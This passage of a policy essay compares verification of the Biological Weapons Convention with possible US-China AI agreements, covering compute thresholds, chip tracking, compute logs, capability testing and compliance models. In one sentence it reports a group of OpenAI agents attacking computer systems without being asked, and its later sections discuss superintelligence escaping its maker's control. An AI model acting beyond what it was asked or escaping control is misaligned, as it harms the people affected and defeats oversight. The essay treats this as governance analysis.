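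A state caught cheating on one treaty may also find that others doubt its word on everything else, as Iraq did. In principle this loss of reputation belongs in D, but nobody can say how much to subtract. The accuser's reputation affects D too, because a cheat has less to fear from an accuser whom others distrust. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxin and chemical weapons in Asia. Roberts thinks this made those allies slower to believe later American charges.

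Moral beliefs are the hardest to fit into the model. Many officials in a government that finds germ weapons repugnant would never consider them, and giving that government a lower T still treats those officials as weighing the option. Moral beliefs can also raise p, since a scientist who thinks the work is wrong is more likely to talk about it.

It is less certain how far they restrain a government when its rivals misbehave. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that armies kept the laws of war mainly when their enemies did, although democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty that the other side had broken. "Unilateral restraint is rare," he concluded. But the victims of an illegal attack usually know it has happened and can threaten to respond in kind. Governments have no such deterrent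 against a rival that breaks its promise inside a closed laboratory.

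## Would an AI agreement be as hard to check?

Governments left the Convention without inspectors partly because growing germs takes only a small, ordinary room. An agreement between states to limit the development or use of advanced AI could contain very different promises. States might promise not to train models above a certain size, build models with dangerous abilities, let AI systems carry out AI research, give AI authority over nuclear launch, or steal and secretly copy one another's models. Some of these activities require huge buildings full of specialised chips, while others leave almost no trace outside a computer.

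In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative examined several possible agreements, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They concluded that states could probably verify many of these agreements without speculative new technology, and could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. American officials were far less hopeful about verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, though data centres are the easiest part of AI to monitor.

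### Large training runs

A company trains an advanced model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and a treaty could forbid any training run above a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking such a limit into three parts: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that chips at known sites are not used to break the rules. New chips are the easiest to track because, unlike fermenters, they depend on a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

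Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of the largest data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

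Large data centres would be much easier to find than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. From above, a site with 1,000 looks much like any other commercial building. A program for spotting data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Mahley spoke in 2001 of thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant biological sites in the United States alone. An AI treaty that covered only large sites would give inspectors far fewer places to watch, but one that also covered small sites would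 bring the number close to Mahley's.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they thought the largest would be difficult to conceal. They also noted that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Inspectors could find a data centre without learning what it is used for. The same chips can train a medical model or a forbidden one, and they look the same afterwards, much like a fermenter that has been cleaned. Inspectors would therefore need records from inside the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors store a coded, time-stamped trace of all the data entering and leaving a site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts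 for that traffic. The method does not help to find undeclared sites.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to deal with both known and unknown sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's, and governments strengthened it only after those failures.

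### Why the threshold has to keep falling

A compute threshold is useful only while compute is a good guide to what a model can do, and governments have a reason to doubt that it is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used under 10²⁶ operations. Better methods had produced most of the recent gains, though Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

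Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, the disclosure makes some existing proposals look lax. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that set an outright cap, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of the highest cap, although both proposals with that cap would also require a licence from 10²⁵. Anthropic itself has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

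The best-known recent estimate of how fast methods improve comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the models' scores on 38 tests, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data behind it. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in much the same way at different sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, log F can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year. That means dividing the compute by e^1.77, which is roughly six.

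At that rate of sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Other estimates vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of threefold a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for catching up with an existing capability at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

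| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, upper end | 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

All of these numbers are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates for the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Some of the measured gains may also appear only in large runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, a modern design needed 6 times less compute than an old one in a tiny run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, the table overstates how much a small secret project would benefit. But progress may have sped up since researchers collected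 the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied how well OpenAI's models predict unseen code after the first stage of training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, though extra compute may explain part of that.

Falling compute needs also make training sites harder for satellites to find. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them need more than nine months for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, then two years later 1,000 of them could reach the same capability in under three months, at a site that satellites might well miss. To keep covering that capability, the treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold and watch many more buildings, eventually including some too small for anyone to find reliably.

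### Automated research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement, perhaps to a pace that people can't supervise. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare to slow such research through international coordination, according to the Washington think tank IFP.

Outsiders cannot observe research ideas directly, but they could examine how a company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and that auditors check the logs. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent during a slowdown. They acknowledge that the basic scheme would not withstand companies determined to mislabel their work, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.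 Cheating would be harder to detect if a government helped its own companies falsify their logs.

The auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition but say the boundaries are too fuzzy to make it exact. They would rather count too much than too little, and they ignore work that needs little computing. Biological inspectors would have had similar trouble deciding what counted as "protective" under Article I.

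METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has already tried to judge automated research from inside a company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that no rival government could expect to see. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. In 2001 a biological inspector could often have checked a drug company's plant without learning anything of great value to a competitor, if the practice visits were a fair guide. With automated research, the evidence that would reassure a rival may also be what would help the rival's own research.

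Inspectors would also have to look beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. Employees might reveal information missing from the logs. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests whistleblower protection, among other mechanisms, and defectors did more than any formal procedure to expose the Soviet germ programme.

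### Dangerous capabilities

A ban on dangerous AI capabilities would target the harm directly, but inspectors could not test for a capability as they test for a chemical. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the compliance rules of 33 arms-control treaties, notes that an AI inspector would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. That judgment requires experts whom AI companies may pay $500,000 to $3 million a year, while nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. The tests would also need frequent revision, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

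Inspectors could still test any model a developer handed over, for example to see whether it can write attack code. A bad result would be strong evidence, but a good one would be weaker evidence, since the developer might have kept back a stronger version and a model can gain abilities after the tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that performed about equally well after the first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more of a later kind of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Measurements from the first stage alone would have missed the difference.

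Checking this promise for declared models is about as hard as checking a declared vaccine plant, and checking it for hidden models is at least as hard as checking a hidden laboratory.

### Nuclear launch and stolen models

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No satellite could confirm that either country has kept the agreement. The relevant software runs inside command systems that are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and a state that let inspectors in could change the software after they left. It is also hard to define what would break the promise. If a computer warns of an attack and recommends a response, and an officer has four minutes to approve it, an observer might reasonably doubt who is deciding. Other states could study military manuals, exercises and public statements, but they would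 mostly see what the government wanted to show them. The biological laboratories of 2001 were easier to check, because at least some were ordinary workplaces that governments were willing to open to visitors.

Theft is different because the victim may notice it. A trained model is a set of files, and a company that watches its network may catch someone copying them, though it may struggle to prove which government was responsible. If the company notices nothing, nobody else is likely to, because the thief needs no large training run and the original files stay in place, so an inspector cannot count what is missing. A microbe taken from a culture collection is hard to detect for the same reason, since a few cells are enough to grow more.

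A state can also copy much of a model's ability without touching its files, by training a smaller model on its answers. In an early example that Ho cites, the copy kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. Outsiders might spot stolen models if a state ran them for millions of users, which takes a lot of chips, but they could not show that no copy existed.

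### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to look for checks that both sides could accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how governments could turn broad aims into specific claims that can be checked. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. According to the paper, the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

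Published work suggests that some methods of checking an AI agreement are more mature than others. Outside experts already audit a few companies, though only on terms the companies accept. The technology for tracking chips and monitoring power use is fairly well understood, but no international body yet does either for AI. Mathematical proofs of what a computer has done are promising in theory but are the least ready for use across a whole data centre. Rerunning a job to see whether it gives the same result is simpler, but still difficult because a small change in software can alter the result.

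Cryptographic proofs appeal to both sides because they could protect secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. An article in Lawfare makes much the same case for an agreement between the United States and China.

Daley is more cautious. He imagines a treaty under which each country declares its large training runs in advance and a joint office checks records of chip use against lists of chips. Even the totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, they might show how quickly the country could mobilise. AI that is better at finding violations will also be better at drawing such inferences, so a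 government has to consider what future systems could learn from the data it hands over today.

Daley expects this to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts its data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the request increases the fear. A better monitor could therefore make agreement less likely, which is a version of the problem Coe and Vaynman described. Daley proposes letting the state that fears spying verify exactly what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. Researchers have measured such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the safeguards would hold across a whole treaty against a determined intelligence service. The cycle he describes is also an untested prediction, since no such treaty exists.

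### How much checking is enough?

Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that technical evidence cannot settle what counts as "adequate" verification. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a cheat would lose if caught. Kissinger made a similar political judgement in 1971 when he called a complaint procedure adequate for germ weapons.

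Governments would likewise have to agree how large a secret AI run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. The table uses the modest standard that Leonard applied to biology in 2001, under which checks need only make cheating riskier.

| Promise | What outsiders could observe | Compared with biological sites in 2001 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a high compute threshold | Large data centres, chip sales, power use and, with access, records of the chips' work | Easier | Could be checked |
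| No training run above a low threshold | The same at declared sites, little elsewhere | About as hard | Partly checked |
| No automated AI research | Logs of chip use, audits, employees' accounts | Fewer main sites, but more damaging secrets | Partly checked |
| No dangerous capability | Tests of models that developers hand over | About as hard | Partly checked; trust for hidden models |
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | Manuals, exercises and statements | Harder | Trust |
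| No theft or hidden copying of models | Break-ins that the victim detects | Harder | Trust |

An AI agreement could therefore be verified for the largest training runs, at least for now. Biological weapons inspectors never had anything so visible to check, and the advantage may not last. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI early. According to Daley, scientists spent two decades working out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. If governments took that long over AI while efficiency rose anything like sixfold a year, the capabilities they had set out to limit would no longer need a large data centre.

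## Would an unchecked AI agreement hold or invite cheating?

Like the Convention, an AI agreement without inspectors would depend on how much states wanted what they had given up. The table compares the two cases on eight conditions relevant to this.

| Condition | Germ weapons around 1972 | Advanced AI in 2026 | Which ban is easier to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for states with nuclear weapons | High in cyber operations, uncertain but promising elsewhere | Germ weapons |
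| Commercial value | None for the weapons; medicine stayed legal | Very high, often for the same models that armies want | Germ weapons |
| Advantage to the first mover | Small | Possibly decisive, though experts disagree | Germ weapons |
| Harm to the cheat itself | Mainly from accidents or from using the weapon | Possibly catastrophic, though experts disagree | AI, if states believe in the danger |
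| Number of capable actors | Many, since growing germs is cheap | One or two countries at the frontier | AI, for now |
| Speed of change | Slow | Very fast | Germ weapons |
| Renunciation by a leading power | The United States in 1969 | None | Germ weapons |
| Moral revulsion | Old and widespread | Widespread worry | Germ weapons |

### What a cheat could gain

Lamberth and Scharre, who study military technology, think governments considering arms control weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness". Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have banned only the latter worldwide because nuclear weapons are so useful to the states that have them. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Biological weapons fitted that description in 1972, at least in the American view, but AI does not.

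Some of AI's military value is already visible. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's disclosures. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its software to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, although only about four of the intrusions succeeded. In April 2026 it said a new model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system. A government would be reluctant to give up such abilities while a rival might be keeping them, even though neither case shows that AI would win a war.

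The commercial difference is even larger. Biological weapons had no commercial market, and the Convention did not restrict vaccine makers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a possible treaty, Scher (2025) compared AI with the refrigerant and aerosol chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while the shares of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing a year's sales with a company's share value exaggerates the gap, but AI is clearly a much bigger business. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion partnership to build AI data centres, though Dodge and Hochberg say that actual spending has lagged well behind. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced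 investments of more than $53 billion in 2025 as part of its own plan for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.

This industry would also give a cheating government good cover. The Soviet Union had to set up Biopreparat and pretend it mainly made medicines. A government that broke an AI agreement could hide the work inside a real commercial company.

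An AI agreement has the advantage that only a few countries lead the field. *America First*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, one at the leading edge of ability, and so might be able to slow progress alone. That is a generous view of the American lead, since Chinese developers are not far behind, but an agreement between two governments could still cover most of the leading work today. Lamberth and Scharre note that American and Soviet leaders found arms control easier because only two superpowers had to agree. The advantage will shrink if the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling.

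### Nobody has given AI up

No leading AI power has done anything like Nixon's 1969 renunciation of germ weapons. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the American government as "aggressively dismissing" global governance of AI. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Xi Jinping said at that month's summit that AI must always stay under human control, but this principle would still allow China to build more of it.

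Company leaders have gone further than governments, but not as far as Nixon did, partly because a developer can sincerely fear its own technology and still fear a rival's more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in September 2026, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that slowing down did not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Anthropic itself has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power.

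The closest parallel to Nixon's decision is a proposal that the United States slow down first and seek an international agreement afterwards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Slowing down would also be a stronger signal than Nixon's, because the United States would be sacrificing progress in its most valuable industry. But other governments would have to believe the slowdown was real, and they might well suspect a secret project.

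### Does public fear amount to a taboo?

Many Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). In an earlier poll for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

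Two public appeals in 2025 sought rules to address this unease. In September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, a deadline they seem likely to miss. In October, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

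None of this yet amounts to a taboo. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Statement, whose ban would last "until there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories therefore objected to a danger that better science might remove. The Convention's parties promised "never in any circumstances" to make germ weapons, and nobody proposes to lift that ban if the weapons become safer.

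People also worry about AI for many reasons. Josefely lists several, including electricity use, lost jobs, inequality, cyberattacks and the concentration of political power. A voter who wants fewer data centres nearby may support a slowdown, but would not necessarily be horrified by a secret military model elsewhere. The taboo against germ weapons had a simpler and more personal basis, which was disgust at disease.

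How governments behave is probably the best test. States have hidden their germ weapons since 1975, but governments and companies boast about AI. Scher points out that companies usually publicise their large data centres because they are proud of them. After the September summit, the White House said the two countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", which a government ashamed of the technology would be unlikely to choose.

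A taboo could still develop, as one did against gas after governments banned gas shells in 1899. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces come to rely on it. People may feel revulsion at particular uses of AI, such as letting a machine decide on its own to launch nuclear missiles, sooner than at AI as a whole. But supporters of an agreement cannot assume today that shame would do much to enforce it.

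### The case that a ban binds only the honest

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make one of the strongest cases against AI arms control in their essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that is generally sceptical of arms control. They argue that American courts and officials make companies obey the country's treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party can make sure Chinese companies ignore them, so an agreement would slow only the United States. China is behind in AI models and the chips they run on, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it caught up. They think this is why China favours international rules.

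Dodge and Hochberg add that inspectors could not solve the problem, because the same model can write a legal brief, help with a fraud and assist in protein design in a single day, with no visible change for an inspector to find. They also argue from history. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles but did not stop it, and the Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping arms-control treaties. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny chips and expertise to its rivals.

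The Soviet germ programme supports their main point better than the examples they choose, because the Soviet Union expanded it just as its rivals promised not to have one. Critics of the red-lines call raised the same case after its organisers had cited the Convention as proof that hostile states can cooperate. These critics repeated an account that some former Soviet biologists had taken the lack of checks as a hint that the Americans were cheating too, since a treaty without verification otherwise seemed pointless. If so, leaving out inspections can make states suspect each other as well as give them a chance to cheat. The organisers answered that they knew this history and had asked for verification and enforcement because of it.

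Other parts of the argument are weaker. Dodge and Hochberg say that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating", but the CIA secretly kept germs and toxins that the president had ordered destroyed. The Versailles example concerns violations that everyone knew about, so it is evidence about enforcement rather than the lack of verification. Their own remedy also has gaps, since they describe a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips and at least eleven Chinese organizations that tried to get access to such chips through cloud services.

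Dodge and Hochberg also assume that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States would have to threaten to throttle trade to get one. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the common belief that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. These are predictions about a government that deliberates in secret, and none has had a real test. But even if Dodge and Hochberg are wrong about China, an unchecked agreement could fail because American officials think they might be right.

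### Treaty supporters want checks too

Almost nobody proposes an AI agreement that simply copies the Convention. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites it among several precedents for a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. He uses these precedents to show that governments already regulate dangerous technology and that an AI treaty would not be "totally unprecedented". He does not use the Convention as a model for compliance. He would like to be sure that other countries were not working on superintelligence, and said "I don't just want to take them at their word".

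Scher's draft treaty would create an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Countries would move their AI chips into sites that the body could monitor, and any member could ask for an inspection of a suspected secret data centre. The treaty would also ban most AI research, because better methods could otherwise make up for limited computing power. Scher admits that the research ban looks hard to check and calls it one of the plan's weak points, so this part of the treaty would be close to unchecked in practice.

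AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler method. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad access to the buildings and to staff messages. This would need no new technology, but governments would have to tolerate an extraordinary amount of foreign access. In 1971, Kissinger thought neither superpower would accept that.

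James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, thinks calls for any international AI agreement are "premature". In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), apparently written in September 2025, he argues that governments would first have to share a sense of threat, then agree that they need to act on it, and keep the number of participants small. The Cuban Missile Crisis did much to create that sense of threat for nuclear weapons. Lewis thinks too little is known about AI to write lasting technical limits, and would prefer to amend existing treaties.

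Since then, the sense of threat has grown among the public and company leaders, but less clearly among heads of government. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both presidents seemed uninterested in slowing AI development, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for it. Lewis's political judgement therefore still looks sound. His advice to wait is more doubtful because inspectors need years to develop their methods and the technology is moving quickly.

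### Is a leaky agreement better than none?

Lamberth and Scharre argue that an imperfect agreement can be worth having. Even the most successful agreements have violators, and in their view partly successful ones can still make relations more stable and protect civilians. They also find that it matters little whether a promise is legally binding, because states keep their promises mostly out of fear that rivals will respond in kind. But they consider verification essential if an agreement is to last, and they favour narrow limits on particular military uses of AI over a general ban.

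Governments often accept arms-control treaties without oversight. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 such treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They call this a political choice, and a fragile one. Their count does not show whether those treaties worked.

Wan and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons openly. Wan and colleagues still think the ban has damaged the reputations of states that use them. It may also have saved lives, because countries that give up the weapons leave fewer unexploded bomblets for children to find.

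Partial compliance helps with some AI risks but not others. If ten states promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on hospitals and eight keep the promise, hospitals are safer. But if the worry is that one uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, a general halt that nine states kept and one broke could fail completely, even though its compliance record would look better than most treaties'.

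Supporters of a halt can answer that even an imperfect one would slow down a country that cheated. A secret project could not sell its model openly, recruit widely or publicise its results, so it would lose much of the commercial reward that drives AI today. Secrecy damaged Soviet germ research in similar ways. The delay would help if other countries used it to make AI safer or find the project.

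In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a related lesson from nuclear arms control, that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Both argue for imperfect checks rather than none.

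### Would self-interest enforce a ban?

A ban might hold without inspectors if governments believed that superintelligence might escape its maker's control as soon as it exists. They would then not build it even in secret. A germ weapon, by contrast, harms its owner mainly if it leaks or if someone uses it. Scher lists this danger to the maker among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which give their owners an advantage.

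The compliance inequality can include this danger. R is still the value of mutual restraint and T the value of cheating successfully. Let r be the cheat's own estimate of the chance that it loses control of the AI, and let L be how much it would then lose. Cheating undetected is now worth

(1 − r)T − rL

If nobody could ever detect the cheating, the state would still comply as long as R was at least this large, which means that

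r ≥ (T − R) / (T + L)

For the valuable weapon in the earlier example, R = 10 and T = 30. If L is 100, the state needs no outside pressure to comply as long as it puts the risk at about 15 per cent or more. If its estimate is lower, other states have to make up the difference by detecting violations. The table assumes that if they caught a project, they would stop it before it became dangerous, and the cheat would get 5, as before.

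| Cheat's estimate of the risk | Value of cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 80% |
| 5% | 23.5 | 73% |
| 10% | 17 | 58% |
| 15% | 10.5 | 9% |
| 20% | 4 | None |

The numbers are invented, but in this example a small increase in fear could remove most of the need for inspectors. A state that puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent still needs close watching, while one that puts it at 15 per cent needs hardly any. The result also depends on L. A government that thought losing control would be ten times worse, with L at 1,000, would hold back at a risk of only 2 per cent.

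Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more complete model, in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible.

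The model by Roussel and colleagues produces four situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are almost level. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses while the state behind it races on because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues admit there seems to be little room for a pause at present, but they think it is growing as people take the danger more seriously. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, though readers can check the mathematics.

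The self-interest argument is therefore sound, but it depends on what governments believe. If every government able to build superintelligence were convinced that it would probably destroy its maker, a ban would need few inspectors.

### When governments disagree about the danger

Governments are unlikely to agree on r. Roussel and colleagues report that the median researcher puts the risk of human extinction at around 5 per cent, and that 38 to 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of some extremely bad outcome. According to ABC News, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. The table changes fastest in this range, so two well-informed governments could read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

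Suppose one government puts the risk at 20 per cent and its rival puts it at 5 per cent. With L at 100, the first would keep an unchecked promise and the second would break it. The agreement would bind the more frightened state, which may not be the more honest one. That state would still be exposed to the danger it fears, because its rival could lose control of an AI that harmed everyone.

Two governments that both fear superintelligence may still race to build it. If one believes the other is building it anyway, holding back removes only part of the danger and may leave that government weaker if its rival's project goes well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an "assurance dilemma", in which each side would rather stop but neither can confirm that the other has.

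Governments may also misjudge the risk. The officers and scientists who run a secret programme have an interest in telling their leaders that it is safe, much as Soviet biologists had an interest in their leaders believing in an American threat. Leaders may also think other countries' projects are reckless but their own are careful. A hidden project might be more dangerous than an open one, since fewer outsiders could point out its mistakes.

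States that disagree about the risk can sometimes still make a deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* models the choice between racing and joining a treaty as depending on a state's chance of winning the race, the value it puts on winning and its estimate of the risk of doom. Even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might rationally join a treaty under plausible assumptions. If it still preferred to race, the state behind could offer it concessions. But the leader would want to know that the other state was keeping its side of the deal, so checks would still be needed.

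### A general halt and narrower promises

A general halt on advanced AI would put the most strain on an unchecked agreement because it would cover the uses that states and companies value most. A country that was behind when the halt began might also resent having to stay behind, which in the model lowers R for that country. If R falls from 10 to 6 in the valuable-weapon example, leaving aside any fear of losing control, the necessary chance of detection rises from 80 to 96 per cent. A harsher penalty, such as Salib's trade threat, could reduce the necessary chance of detection to 48 per cent if it lowered D from 5 to −20.

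The longer a pause lasts, the better detection would need to be. The economist Li Gan modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it learns less from the leader as it catches up. If it began cheating on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it began after two years, it would need only 5.7 months because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The leader would then have less than half as long to notice and respond.

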